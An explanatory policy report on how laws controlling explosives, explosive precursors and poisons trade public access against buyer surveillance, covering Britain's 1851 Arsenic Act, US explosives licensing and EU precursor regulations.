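# How controls on dangerous chemicals and explosives traded access against surveillance

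## What is controlled, and how can it be controlled?

Governments control explosives, poisons and the chemicals used to make them to keep them from a small number of dangerous people while letting everyone else use them lawfully. These products range from dynamite to garden fertiliser. Some laws bar the public from having a product, while others allow its sale but monitor who buys it. Most countries use both approaches, and the mix determines what ordinary people give up for security.

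### Explosives and their ingredients

Hardly anyone except mines, quarries and demolition firms needs finished explosives such as dynamite, so a government can require buyers to hold a permit without affecting most people. A precursor is a chemical that has lawful uses but that someone can also use to make an explosive, a chemical weapon or an illegal drug. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), which the US Department of Homeland Security requested, uses the term "homemade explosive" for one that people make by blending precursors or making them react.

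Most homes contain precursors. ProtectUK's *Selling Chemicals Responsibly* (2022), a British police leaflet for shopkeepers, lists fertiliser, cold packs, hair bleach, disinfectant, nail polish remover, camping-stove fuel and drain cleaner among the products that may contain one. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) adds printer ink, shampoo and carpet cleaner. Industry uses the same chemicals at greater strength to treat metal surfaces and make medicines. Nearly everyone who buys a bottle of disinfectant has an innocent reason, so a shopkeeper learns almost nothing about the buyer from the sale.

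The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), the main European law on explosives precursors, sets three criteria for deciding which chemicals to control: how great a threat the chemical poses, how much of it is traded, and whether a lower concentration would still work for lawful uses while being much less likely to be used in a bomb. Because bomb-makers can change ingredients quickly, the Regulation lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add chemicals to the reporting list without a new law.

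Even a perfect list of precursors would leave a gap, because most explosives incidents reported in the United States involve commercial explosives, fireworks or gunpowder. The National Academies warned that no restriction on precursors can end the threat while those products remain available.

### The methods

In this report, a ban stops members of the public from buying or holding a product but still allows professional users to do so. European law distinguishes the two groups by the buyer's purpose. A part-time farmer with a small plot counts as a professional user and may buy strong ammonium nitrate fertiliser, but someone who gardens for pleasure may not, however large the garden.

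A licence is permission that a named person obtains in advance, after checks. In Britain, a hobbyist who wants a strong acid to etch metal at home applies for one to the Home Office, the interior ministry. Under its guidance for sellers, *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons*, the seller compares the customer's face with the photo identification, matches the identification to the licence, checks that the licence covers this product at this strength and in this amount, and records the sale on the back of the licence.

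Under a register, buyers don't need permission, but the seller records each sale and the buyer's identity. In American pharmacies, for example, buyers of some cold medicines show identification and sign a log because the medicines contain a drug precursor.

A suspicious-transaction report is a seller's notice to the authorities that a purchase, or an attempted one, looks wrong. A customer at a garden centre might want an unusual amount of a product, refuse to explain why, insist on paying cash or just seem nervous. The Home Office lists each of these as a warning sign. British sellers must report within 24 hours and can go to prison for up to three months if they don't. The duty also covers chemicals that anyone may buy without a licence or an explanation.

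An end-user declaration is a buyer's signed statement of who will use a product and for what. A swimming-pool firm that orders strong disinfectant gives its name, its trade and the intended use, and the seller judges whether these details are consistent. Under the EU Regulation, sellers keep this information for 18 months and show it to inspectors or police on request.

Supervision of suppliers places duties further up the supply chain, on factories, warehouses, wholesalers and websites. A chemical depot may have to guard its stock against theft, for example. In 2007 the US Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to identify high-risk chemical sites and regulate their security. Europe may soon extend such duties for drug precursors. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed merging the two existing European laws on them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).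 Two committees of the European Parliament backed draft rules in November 2026, under which online marketplaces would have to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026).

Governments can also change the product so that it still serves its ordinary purpose but is less suited to dangerous uses, as with the weaker grade of disinfectant sold in supermarkets. European law sets a strength limit for each restricted chemical, and the public may freely buy products below that limit. In practice the methods reinforce one another, because a British seller has grounds to report a customer who refuses the weaker grade.

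### Two burdens on ordinary users

An ordinary user, meaning a member of the public with a lawful private purpose, can lose access or privacy under these rules. Losing access means going without the product or using a weaker one. When the product is still for sale, the user loses privacy if someone records the purchase, checks the buyer's background or passes the buyer's name to the police.

A control can restrict access, record who buys, or do both. A ban stops a gardener from buying fertiliser but creates no record of them, while a pharmacy log lets a person with a cold buy medicine once they sign for it. A licence does some of both, since European authorities must consider an applicant's need, criminal record and storage plans, and must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt the purpose. Most customers never notice reporting, but a few are reported to the police. Shy people who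 like to pay in cash are more likely than others to be reported.

European legislators acknowledged the second burden in the preamble to the Regulation, which states that handling buyers' data, and disclosing it when a sale looks suspicious, interferes with the fundamental right to private life. When the National Academies compared packages of these methods, they likewise treated restricting access, gathering information and limiting disruption to lawful trade as separate objectives.

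### The Arsenic Act 1851

Britain combined several of these methods in the mid-nineteenth century to control arsenic, which was then an everyday product. *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"* (Bartrip, 1992) describes how farmers dipped sheep and steeped grain in it, householders put it down for rats, doctors prescribed it for skin disease, and manufacturers coloured wallpaper, clothes and toys with it. Anyone could buy it, often from a grocer. In one magazine's story, a little girl in a village shop asked for tea, sugar, soap, currants, red herrings, flour and two ounces of arsenic.

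Arsenic also killed people, though seldom through the murders that alarmed the public. Coroners in England and Wales reported 540 deaths by poison for 1837 and 1838, of which 185 involved arsenic. Bartrip accepts the view of earlier historians that accidents at home and at work were the main danger and that murder by poison was rare. In the eleven years from 1839, courts across the United Kingdom tried 239 people for murder or attempted murder with poison of any kind. The campaign for a law nevertheless focused on "secret poisoning". Doctors and pharmacists led it, and both stood to gain because unqualified druggists were taking their customers. Members of the Pharmaceutical Society, when surveyed, favoured a ban on retail sale by two to one, but its committee decided against a ban on the ground that legitimate trade needed arsenic.

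The UK Parliament passed the *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* because, as its opening states, "the unrestricted Sale of Arsenic facilitates the Commission of Crime". Before handing over the arsenic, the seller had to record in a book the date, the quantity, the purpose, and the buyer's name, address and occupation, and both had to sign the entry. If the seller did not know the buyer, someone who knew them both had to witness the sale and sign too. The buyer had to be of full age. The seller also had to mix the arsenic with soot or indigo beforehand, so that the colourless poison would show in food. In a specimen entry printed with the Act, John Thomas, a labourer at Elm Farm in Hendon, buys arsenic to steep wheat, and James Stone of Grove Farm vouches for him.

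Buyers could get uncoloured arsenic if they said that colouring would spoil it for some use outside farming, but they had to buy at least ten pounds, far more than an ordinary household purchase. The rules did not cover prescribed medicines or wholesale orders to retailers. Sellers who broke the rules, buyers who lied and witnesses who vouched for a stranger each faced a penalty of up to £20.

The Act combined a register with a stated purpose, an early form of the end-user declaration. The witness rule was a know-your-customer check, which requires a supplier to establish who a customer is before serving them. The soot requirement changed the product itself. Every retail buyer gave up some privacy, but adults kept their access unless they were new to a district and knew nobody who could vouch for them. The minister in charge, the Earl of Carlisle, wanted to restrict sales to men but dropped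 the idea after women protested.

Bartrip calls this the first restriction on the sale of poisons in the United Kingdom. Ireland had a very similar law sixty years earlier, before its union with Great Britain. The Irish Statute Book's *Apothecaries' Hall Act, 1791* required a signed entry for small sales of arsenic and forbade sales to strangers, also with a £20 penalty. The witness requirement has a modern counterpart in the Home Office's guidance for applicants, *Explosives precursors and poisons licences*, which asks for identity documents that another person has countersigned.

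Carlisle expected little from the bill. He confined it to arsenic partly because a law might keep ignorant people from using one poison but could not so easily stop knowledgeable people from switching to another, which is now called substitution. The government also deliberately kept the debate in Parliament short to avoid giving people ideas.

Enforcement was weak from the start. A druggist in Accrington paid a £5 fine for selling uncoloured arsenic to a minor, but the toxicologist Alfred Taylor said in 1857 that he had never heard of a penalty under the Act. He believed sellers often broke it. At the time he still thought it had done "some good", though others thought it had only sent would-be poisoners to different substances. A few years later, after investigating the retail trade for the government's medical officer, Taylor called the Act "a dead letter, so far as the public safety is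 concerned". Grocers and village shopkeepers were selling uncoloured arsenic to anyone who gave even a flimsy excuse.

Even a seller who followed the rules could not check what a buyer said. Madeleine Smith, who stood trial in 1857 for poisoning her lover, had bought arsenic three times. *Poisons and Poisoners* (1891), an article in *The Hospital*, records that her excuse was that she needed it to kill rats. A register can help investigators after a death, but it does much less to prevent one when the buyer is respectable and has a plausible story.

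Bartrip finds little reason to think that the Act significantly influenced the overall number of poisonings. He bases this on the Act's narrow terms, the lack of enforcement and the testimony of witnesses such as Taylor. He has no count of arsenic deaths before and after the Act, and he says nobody can gauge how many sellers complied. The Act also did nothing about accidents in the wholesale trade. In Bradford in 1858, a druggist's assistant supplied a confectioner with arsenic by mistake, and the resulting peppermints poisoned some 200 people, 20 of whom died. Enforcement began with an 1868 law that allowed only qualified pharmacists to sell a range of poisons, which gave the Pharmaceutical Society a commercial reason to prosecute everyone else who sold them.

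### The attacks behind the modern laws

Bombings drove most of the later law on explosives precursors. In Northern Ireland in the 1970s, paramilitary groups made bombs from farm fertiliser. The authorities banned ammonium nitrate, the main ingredient, and the bombers turned to other chemicals. In April 1995 a truck bomb made with ammonium nitrate killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City. Congress ordered a study of possible controls and in 2008 told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of the chemical, but the National Academies reported that the rule was still unfinished by 2018. In July 2005 suicide bombers with homemade explosives killed 52 people on London's transport network. The EU adopted a plan for the security of explosives in 2008, and the Commission proposed a law on precursors in 2010. In July 2011, before that law had passed, a Norwegian extremist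 who had bought fertiliser by pretending to farm set off a bomb in Oslo that killed eight people. The EU adopted its first EU-wide restrictions in 2013, and they applied from September 2014. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists the Paris attacks of November 2015 among those in which terrorists used homemade explosives. After those attacks and the Brussels bombings of March 2016, the Commission concluded that precursors were still too easy to obtain, and in June 2019 the EU replaced its first law with the stricter Regulation now in force.

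## Which controls limit access, and which watch the buyer?

In 2018 American rules on explosives precursors mostly covered factories, storage and bulk transport. A National Academies committee found little oversight of sales in shops that year, and even less online, so it compared a ban, a licence and a register as ways to keep bombers from buying precursors. The committee could not say which was best overall, but it judged that a ban would stop the most purchases, a licence would yield the best information, and a register would leave ordinary users the widest access.

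### Four options

The committee applied all three controls only to private buyers. Professional users could keep buying if they showed evidence of their commercial status. The National Academies suggested that online buyers could enter a licence number before checkout, or an identity number and an electronic signature if the control was a register.

To keep the comparison fair, the committee added the same supporting measures to each control. Sellers would keep records of sales, undergo inspections, and learn to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. Some inspectors would pose as customers ("mystery shoppers") to check whether a shop follows the rules. Sellers could refuse any sale that looked suspicious.

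The fourth option, "business as usual plus", added supporting measures but no new restriction on who could buy. Governments could require these measures or leave them to trade associations. The committee did not rank this option against the others because a government could choose among its measures. It did list each measure's likely effects, which for reporting and electronic sales records included possible social harms, such as lost freedom. It listed no such harms for telling sellers about the chemicals. No option included warning labels, since a label might help a bomb-maker identify which products to buy.

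### How the three controls ranked

The committee ranked the ban, the licence and the register on seven benefits and seven costs. These six matter most for access and surveillance:

| | Ban | Licence | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops acquisition | Most | Middle | Least |
| Helps to track suspicious buying | Least | Most | Middle |
| Gives early warning through vetting | No | Yes | No |
| Lawful use forgone | Most | Middle | Least |
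| Extra transaction time | Least | Middle | Most |
| Loss of freedom | Most | Middle | Least |

A ban prevents the most acquisition because it closes the legal route to every private buyer. It therefore also leaves more hobbyists and householders without the product, and the committee expected the public to feel most constrained by a ban. It yields the least information because only professional users can still buy legally, and a licence or a register would capture their purchases too.

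It was harder to judge whether a licence or a register would provide better information. More people would buy under a register, so it would produce more entries, but each would contain little beyond a name. A licence holder has passed a check and may have stated a need, so an official can connect each purchase to a particular hobby. The committee thought fewer, fuller records would be more useful for spotting suspicious patterns, but an investigator with a bomb fragment and no suspect might prefer the longer list.

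Only a licence requires vetting, which gives officials early warning because they see the applicant's name before the applicant has bought anything.

The ranking on transaction time depends mainly on the number of sales. Registers cover the most sales, and each sale requires a signature as well as identification. The ranking is a poor guide to the burden on any one buyer, since filling in a licence application may take much longer than signing a register.

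The ranking on freedom is the most debatable. The committee ranked the register best because it reasoned that people feel less constrained when they can still buy the product. But it did not list privacy separately among its seven costs, and it counted the records that licences and registers produce as a benefit. Someone who minds being on a list more than going without a product could reverse the order. The committee warned against "overreaching for data", but its stated reason was the expense of supplying and collecting the details.

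On benefits, the licence equalled or beat the register every time, which left a choice between a licence and a ban. On costs, the register did somewhat better than the licence, largely because someone has to process licence applications. The British Home Office's *EU Regulation on the Marketing and Use of Explosives Precursors* (2013), an assessment that officials wrote before consulting the public, estimated that a ban would cost £41.3 million over ten years and a licence £49.3 million. Most of either sum would go on training shop staff. Neither figure includes lost profits or the effect on customers, the costs on which the American committee ranked a ban worst.

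### A hobbyist and an attacker

Suppose a hobbyist who races engine-powered models and an attacker planning a bombing both want the same strong model-engine fuel, and neither runs a business. The British proposals of 2013 included a ban, a licence and a register, and are detailed enough to work out how each would affect both buyers.

Under a ban, the hobbyist cannot buy the strong fuel, so there is no purchase to record. He can switch to a weaker grade, which is cheaper but which some racers consider less effective. The attacker cannot buy the strong fuel either, and the police hear of him only if the seller finds him suspicious enough to report. He may then give up, look for something else, or claim to be a professional user, in which case the seller has to judge evidence such as tax receipts or a company number.

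Under a licence, the hobbyist applies online to the Home Office and pays a fee, which officials estimated at about £55 if it covered only the cost of processing. Officials check his background, ask for a declaration about his mental health, and consider whether his use is legitimate and whether an alternative would do. If they approve, they notify his doctor. For the next three years he can buy the fuel by showing his licence and identification. At the end of each day, the shop reports the licence numbers customers used. A government department, a doctor and a shop all receive information about him before he can buy one can of fuel. According to the National Academies, the scheme Britain introduced in 2014 kept the background check, a medical check and the three-year term.

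If an attacker with a relevant criminal record applies for a licence, his application may alert the authorities before he has any fuel. If his record is clean and he can pass for a racer, he may get a licence, and the Home Office counted this among the risks of the scheme. If he does not apply, he is in the same position as under a ban. Officials guessed that between 525 and 9,800 people might apply, mainly model racers and owners of swimming pools and hot tubs. The range is wide because they knew very little about private use.

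Under a register, the hobbyist and the attacker can both buy the fuel after showing identification and signing. The shop keeps the record and police can inspect it, though the British proposal left each force to decide how often. The two men's entries look the same, and if a bomb later goes off, detectives have a list of buyers who are nearly all innocent. The Home Office worried that a register might be too weak to prevent misuse.

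With supporting measures alone, both men can again buy the fuel, and they may not have to identify themselves. The authorities learn of a purchase if the seller reports it or keeps records that they can see. A trained shop assistant might notice that the attacker knows nothing about model engines, but might also report the hobbyist if he is more nervous. No assistant meets either man online, and the National Academies noted that some suspicious behaviour may show only face to face.

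### Why no option won

The committee looked for a "dominant option", one that no rival could beat on any count that mattered, and found none. Its rankings showed which options did better but not by how much. For example, a ban stops more purchases than a licence, but the committee could not say how many more, or whether the gain would justify the loss of lawful use. Adding the rankings into a total would have required weighting each item, which the committee declined to do because society is unlikely to value every item equally and its priorities can change.

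A ban, a licence or a register can each come out best, depending on how a government weighs their benefits and costs. In an appendix, a National Academies committee ranked the controls on each of six benefits and six costs, using one to three plus signs. Subtracting the cost signs from the benefit signs gives the ban 2, the licence 0 and the register −2. The committee gave no signs for early warning, because only a licence provides it. Giving the licence three signs for early warning puts it first. Without those extra signs, counting two costs double (forgone sales and use, and lost freedom) produces a three-way tie at −4, and counting them triple puts the register first.

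The committee also measured benefits only indirectly, by ranking capabilities such as impeding purchases or tracking suspicious behaviour. It did not estimate the number of bombings or deaths prevented, which a government would want to know. The National Academies gave two main reasons why such estimates are so hard. Attacks in countries like the United States are rare and varied, and much of the information about them is secret, so analysts have little data. Attackers also adapt to new rules in ways that analysts cannot foresee. The Home Office had the same problem and left the value of its benefits blank. American officials have sometimes asked instead how often a rule would have to prevent a major attack to pay for itself.

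The committee then listed eight uncertainties that it could not rank for lack of evidence, including evasion, displacement and discriminatory profiling. It guessed that a ban is probably the hardest control to evade, but that it may for that reason be the most likely to push an attacker towards another chemical or another kind of weapon. The National Academies pointed out that the new method could do more damage than the old one. The committee also guessed that a register is probably the easiest control to evade and gives attackers the least reason to change their plans.

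Sellers could profile customers under any of the controls, because they may turn away anyone who seems suspicious and may act on prejudice when they do. The committee thought a register might create more opportunities for profiling, since it involves more sales and leaves more to the seller's judgement. Sellers can also be too cautious. Under a ban, a shop might wrongly refuse a professional user, while under a register it might only ask for identification unnecessarily.

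The rankings do not account for theft or a switch to a different weapon. The ban's first place for stopping acquisition applies only to private purchases through legal channels. The committee therefore treated its comparison as a starting point and recommended that the Department of Homeland Security analyse specific rules in much more detail. It also recommended that the federal government give more support to voluntary measures in the meantime.

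### Testing a single scale

Twenty years earlier, a previous committee had put similar methods on one scale. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) listed five options "in order of increasing stringency":

1. voluntary programmes run by industry
2. proof of identity from buyers, with sellers keeping records
3. licences for sellers and permits for buyers
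4. sale only in a form that cannot detonate
5. restricting or banning sales to certain markets

The idea was that the government could tighten controls if the threat grew, since a measure that seems excessive when major bombings are rare may seem reasonable once they are frequent.

The order of the list is a rough guide to how much each control limits access, but surveillance of private buyers is heaviest in the middle. Voluntary programmes leave access open and collect little information beyond reports on the few customers who worry a seller. Identification and record-keeping add every buyer's name. Permits collect more about each person but cover fewer people, so whether they involve more surveillance than record-keeping depends on whether one counts the people on file or the details held on each. Changing the product requires no information about anyone, and a ban requires very little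 about private buyers.

In its advice on bagged fertiliser, the 1998 committee treated limiting access and watching the buyer as alternatives. It recommended that shops selling to small customers either stock only mixtures that cannot detonate, or ask buyers for identification and keep records. Each shop could choose whichever cost it less. Gardeners would have fewer fertilisers to choose from but complete privacy if their shop took the first option, and could buy the original product but would have to give their names if it took the second. The National Research Council accepted either as adequate against the threat at the time, although they are two places apart on its list.

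A ban also requires more checking than its place on the scale suggests, because sellers still have to separate professional users from everyone else. Otherwise, anyone could get round the ban by claiming to have a business. Licences and registers that cover only private buyers need the same check. Those checked include people such as self-employed metalworkers, who may have little paperwork to prove that their businesses exist. European sellers reported difficulty telling the two groups apart, and the National Academies thought the United States might need new credentials for businesses. EUbusiness' *Stricter EU rules against homemade explosives into force* (2021) reported that, under EU rules that took effect in February 2021, sellers had to verify a customer's identity and need for a restricted chemical.

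## How are finished explosives licensed and traced?

American law mostly does not need to distinguish professional users of finished explosives from private ones, because nearly everyone needs federal permission to receive them. A quarry company and a landowner who wants to blast out a tree stump both apply to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department. But gunpowder, consumer fireworks and kits that become explosive only when mixed are largely exempt.

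### Getting and keeping a licence

Federal licensing dates from the Organized Crime Control Act of 1970. Under that law a product is an explosive if its primary or common purpose is to explode, which covers dynamite, black powder and detonators but not fertiliser. The act required manufacturers, importers and dealers to hold a licence, but users needed a permit only if they bought explosives in another state or moved them across a state line. The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 extended the permit requirement to people who bought and used explosives within one state, starting on 24 May 2003 (ATF, 2003).

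A company that wants to blast rock first gives ATF the names of the managers who control its explosives business and of every employee who will possess explosives. These employees include drivers, warehouse staff, blasters and any site supervisor who keeps the keys to the store. The managers also send ATF their fingerprints and photographs. ATF uses FBI records to check whether anyone in either group is barred from having explosives. The bars cover felons, fugitives, illegal drug users, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, most foreigners without permanent residence, people dishonourably discharged from the military, and those who have renounced their US citizenship. Anyone who fails the check can appeal or ask for an exemption, but may not handle explosives in the meantime.

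An investigator then visits. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of ATF's Explosives Inspection Program* (2013) describes the procedure. The investigator interviews the applicant, confirms who owns the business, and checks that its magazines (secure stores for explosives) suit the type and amount it plans to keep. Magazines must also stand a minimum distance from roads, railways and buildings. ATF has 90 days to decide on an application, and an ordinary user permit lasts three years.

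A seller must check that the company's permit is valid before each sale. The company records what it acquires and what it uses or passes on, writes a daily summary of what enters and leaves each magazine, and keeps these records for five years. Anyone who discovers a theft or loss from their stock must report it to ATF and the local authorities within 24 hours, according to ATF's *U.S. Bomb Data Center*. An investigator returns at least once every three years to count the explosives and compare the total with the company's records. Under the ATF rule that put the 2002 Act into effect, inspectors can examine storage without a warrant.

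ATF's *Fact Sheet* for fiscal year 2025 lists 8,955 active licences and permits, of which 5,576 were ordinary user permits. ATF carried out 3,304 compliance inspections that year and found no violations in 2,736 of them. By far the most common violation was a late or inaccurate daily summary, and only six inspections led to a recommendation to revoke the licence or permit. In 920 inspections of new applicants, the applicant was denied in two and dropped out in 195. The low number of denials is weak evidence about the value of vetting, since people who expect to fail have little reason to apply.

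Congress also created a cheaper "limited permit" for people who buy explosives occasionally. ATF planned to charge $25 for it, and the holder can receive explosives up to six times a year from suppliers in the same state. ATF (2023) counted only 50 limited permits in fiscal 2022, and the number had fallen to 20 by fiscal 2025. Some occasional users may hold full permits or hire a contractor instead.

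### Gaps in the checks

The 2002 Act required background checks on far more people than ATF was ready to handle. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' Implementation* (2005) found that the FBI had identified 1,157 employees as possibly barred from having explosives. ATF had not resolved the cases of 655 of these employees, who kept their authorisation in the meantime. One of them had at least three felony convictions and had begun a 33-month prison sentence. In a sample of 683 employees, the inspectors found no record of an FBI check on 59.

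Employers also had to report new workers within 30 days, but the inspectors estimated that fewer than 8 per cent of licence holders had reported any new hires in roughly the first 20 months. An unreported worker could handle explosives until the next inspection or renewal, up to three years later.

The delays also hurt workers who might have deserved an exemption. ATF took more than 121 days on average to decide their requests, against a target of 74. IME, the explosives manufacturers' trade association, still wants checks to be faster and clearances to carry over from one employer to the next.

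By 2013 ATF's inspections had improved. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General confirmed that ATF had carried out at least 94 per cent of the storage inspections required between 2006 and 2011. Most of the rest were late, or ATF had lost track of them when a licence number changed. Record-keeping was weaker. Companies that close must give their records to ATF or to a successor, but fewer than half did so, and ATF could do little to punish a company that had already given up its licence. Without those records, an attempt to trace explosives sold years earlier can fail.

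Explosives workers give up some privacy to this surveillance as a condition of their job, but they are a small group, and nearly everyone else gives up none. In September 2004, ATF held 56,589 records on employees who handled explosives, and some people had more than one record.

### Gunpowder, fireworks and target kits

Federal law exempts several explosive products that ordinary users want. Smokeless powder, the propellant in modern ammunition, is exempt if designed for small arms, so people who load their own cartridges can generally buy it without a permit. Owners of antique guns can buy limited amounts of black powder for sporting, recreational or cultural use, although the dealer needs a licence. According to ATF, consumer fireworks are regulated by the Consumer Product Safety Commission and are not subject to the explosives rules. Hobby rocketeers had to go to court over whether they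 needed permits for their motors.

Exploding targets, which go off with a bang when shot, are exempt for a different reason. They are sold as kits of separate ingredients with mixing instructions, and the ingredients do not meet the legal definition of an explosive until the buyer mixes them. ATF regulates commerce in explosives, but the kit is sold before the explosive exists. The National Academies found that no federal agency had explicit authority over sales of the kits, even though an attacker had used them in bombs in New York and New Jersey. The committee could not determine how one main ingredient reached the kit makers, because none of the ingredient's producers sold to them.

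Some states have restricted the kits themselves. The National Academies suggested that Congress could do the same nationally by widening the definition of an explosive or by giving the Department of Homeland Security power over sales. Either change would affect target shooters who have so far needed no federal permission.

### Which explosives turn up in incidents

The exempt products are involved in many more explosions than the products that need a permit. ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report* lists the main explosive material in 1,076 entries for explosions over five years. The table groups the report's categories.

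| Main material | Entries, 2021–25 | Does the buyer need a federal permit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks and other pyrotechnics | 362 | Not for consumer fireworks |
| Homemade explosives | 86 | Not for most ingredients |
| Commercial propellants, such as gunpowder | 45 | Generally not for sporting guns |
| Two-part explosives | 27 | Not if sold unmixed |
| Dynamite, detonating cord and other blasting products | 11 | Yes |
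| Other identified materials | 130 | Varies |
| Unknown | 415 | – |

Of the 661 entries with a known material, 68 per cent involved what ATF classes as commercial explosives, in line with the National Academies' 2018 findings. That label is misleading because most of these were fireworks. Blasting products, the main focus of the licensing system, accounted for under 2 per cent of the 661 entries, and homemade explosives for 13 per cent.

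These shares are rough because investigators had not identified the material in more than a third of the entries, state and local agencies report to ATF voluntarily, and the table includes accidents as well as crimes. ATF classed 254 of the 702 explosions reported for 2025 as bombings, 15 per cent fewer than in 2024, and 195 as accidents. Most of the others had no established cause. The 702 explosions killed 38 people and injured 117.

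Counting incidents also gives a firework in a letterbox the same weight as a truck bomb. Homemade explosives are a small share of American incidents, but the Oklahoma City bomb contained one. A government would look first at fireworks if it wanted fewer explosions, but it has more reason to control precursors if it fears mass murder.

### Marking the explosive instead of vetting the buyer

Governments can also have materials added to the explosive itself, which doesn't require the buyer to pass a background check. Detection markers help security guards find a bomb before it goes off, and identification taggants, usually microscopic coded particles, help detectives afterwards to trace where the explosive came from.

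Plastic explosives give off so little vapour that dogs and machines have trouble finding them, so manufacturers now routinely add a detection marker, a chemical that evaporates readily. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, governments negotiated a convention in Montreal to require these markers. They signed it in March 1991, and it took effect in June 1998. Its 155 parties forbid the production, storage, transport and import of unmarked plastic explosives. The marker is the same whoever buys the explosive, so it provides no information about lawful users. It does not help detect older unmarked stock or homemade explosives.

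Identification taggants help investigators trace an explosive after it has detonated. The best-known type is a plastic speck made of coloured layers, whose order forms a code. Some of the specks survive the blast, and investigators can recover them with a magnet and ultraviolet light. The code identifies the manufacturer and the batch, but investigators still need sales records to find out who bought from that batch. The list of buyers may be long if a manufacturer uses one code for a large batch. Changing the code more often shortens the list but raises the cost.

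In a trial in the late 1970s, American manufacturers added identifying particles called taggants to some explosives, and the particles helped convict a man of a fatal truck bombing in Maryland. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded taggants would be useful against most bombers but least useful against the most skilled. It estimated that a national programme would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The main obstacle was safety, because one smokeless powder and one booster explosive became more reactive in tests when mixed with the particles. The Office thought tagging those products should wait until the problem was solved.

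Manufacturers feared that taggants would cause accidents in their plants and lawsuits afterwards. They also pointed out that particles from one batch could contaminate another and mislead detectives, or end up in the rock and minerals that mines sell. Gun owners objected that taggants might change how powder burns, raise its price, and require shops to record everyone who bought it. Better particles would not answer this last objection, which is about surveillance.

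When Congress ordered a new study in 1996, it excluded black and smokeless powder. A National Research Council committee reported in 1998, supporting markers in plastic explosives but advising against requiring identification taggants at that time. The committee was not convinced that any available taggant was safe and practical for all commercial explosives, or that the benefit would justify the cost at the existing level of threat, and it recommended more research. A separate Council study of gunpowder that year also advised against taggants unless the threat grew. Switzerland has required taggants since 1980, but the United States never has.

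The EU chose a simpler method for civil explosives. Manufacturers put a unique code on each item or its smallest package. The code shows the country, factory and product, and both people and scanners can read it. Each company that handles the item records the code and keeps the record for ten years, so the authorities can find out who last had the item. The system has applied in full since April 2015. It avoids the safety problem because nothing is added to the explosive, but the code is unlikely to survive a blast, so the system is most useful when police recover stolen explosives or an unexploded bomb.

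American tracing is closer to the European method than to taggants. Manufacturers mark explosives with their name and the place, date and shift of production, and ATF follows the sales records from there. ATF's *1991 Explosives Incidents Report* counts 315 traces that year.

### Thefts and bombings since the 1970s

The best evidence for licensing is that thefts of explosives have become rare. ATF's *1978 Annual Report* (1979) counts 362 thefts that year, and the largest group of victims had no licence or permit. *Thefts of Explosives from State and Local Government Storage Facilities Are Few* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts 205 thefts between January 2002 and February 2005, or about 65 a year. In 2025 federal licence holders reported six thefts and 114 losses. ATF says losses typically come from poor paperwork or from misfired charges that could not be retrieved.

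Changes in counting alone are unlikely to explain a fall that large, although the 2025 figure leaves out thefts from anyone without a federal licence. Secure magazines and regular stock checks are a plausible cause, but the 2002 Act cannot explain most of the fall because thefts had already dropped by more than four-fifths by the early 2000s. In 1981 alone, ATF reported 30 per cent fewer thefts and a 70 per cent drop in the quantity stolen. The rules of 1970 may have contributed, but so may better locks or changes in the industry, and these totals cannot separate their effects.

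State and local governments come closest to a comparison group, since they can store explosives without a federal licence or compulsory inspections. They accounted for nine of the 205 thefts, but that count doesn't show whether licensing makes a difference. GAO found that ATF did not collect nationwide information on these stores, so nobody could calculate a theft rate. At least one theft from them was missing from ATF's database.

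The evidence on bombings is weaker. Dynamite was the filling in 251 of the bombs and attempted bombs that ATF recorded in 1978, but it appears only twice in the explosion figures for 2021–25. Bombs filled with gunpowder, which shooters could still buy without a permit, also became much rarer. Black and smokeless powder filled 328 devices in 1978, while commercial propellants of every kind account for 45 entries in 2021–25. The two sets of figures use different definitions, and industry now uses much less dynamite. Even so, since bombs made with licensed and exempt products both became rare, something other than licensing probably explains much of the decline.

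## How did Europe restrict chemicals sold to the public?

American federal law mainly regulates finished explosives and leaves most of their ingredients on ordinary sale. The European Union has also restricted the ingredients since September 2014, and its rules now limit public access to nine chemicals above set concentrations. At first each member state could choose a ban, a licence or a register, so for several years Europe used all three controls, which the National Academies could compare only on paper. The EU abolished the register in 2019.

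### A ban with national exceptions

Regulation 98/2013, the EU's first law on explosives precursors, divided chemicals into two lists. By default, members of the public could not buy, import, possess or use the seven chemicals on the first list above a strength limit. Chemicals on the second list, such as acetone, stayed on open sale, and sellers only had to report suspicious purchases. A country could make exceptions to the ban by licensing private buyers for any of the seven chemicals. For up to three of them, it could instead let people buy without a licence as long as the seller registered the sale.

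Countries made very different choices. The European Commission counted them in its 2018 impact assessment, which made the case for a new law:

| Regime in 2018 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Ban on every restricted chemical | 12 |
| Licence for every restricted chemical | 8 |
| Ban on some, register for others | 5 |
| Ban on some, licence for others | 2 |
| Ban, licence or register, depending on the chemical | 1 |

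Six countries therefore used registers, but none relied on a register alone. An online shop selling one strong disinfectant across Europe might have to refuse a customer in one country, check a licence in another and record a name in a third.

Even countries with the same regime ran it differently. Some granted licences by default, while others granted them only if the applicant gave a reason to. Some did not always check criminal records. Fees, refusal rates and the length of a licence varied, as did how carefully officials considered whether a safer product would do the same job.

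Buyers could take advantage of these differences. One country told the European Commission of at least six cases in which people based in stricter countries had obtained precursors there. The purchases were reported as suspicious and were followed by arrests for making explosives. The count excludes any purchases that went unnoticed.

### Why the EU abolished registers

A register can deter buyers who fear being identified, but the European Commission said actual cases showed that terrorists were willing to give their names, especially if they were planning suicide attacks. It added that inquiries after attacks had often found that the attackers had registered purchases in several places under their real names.

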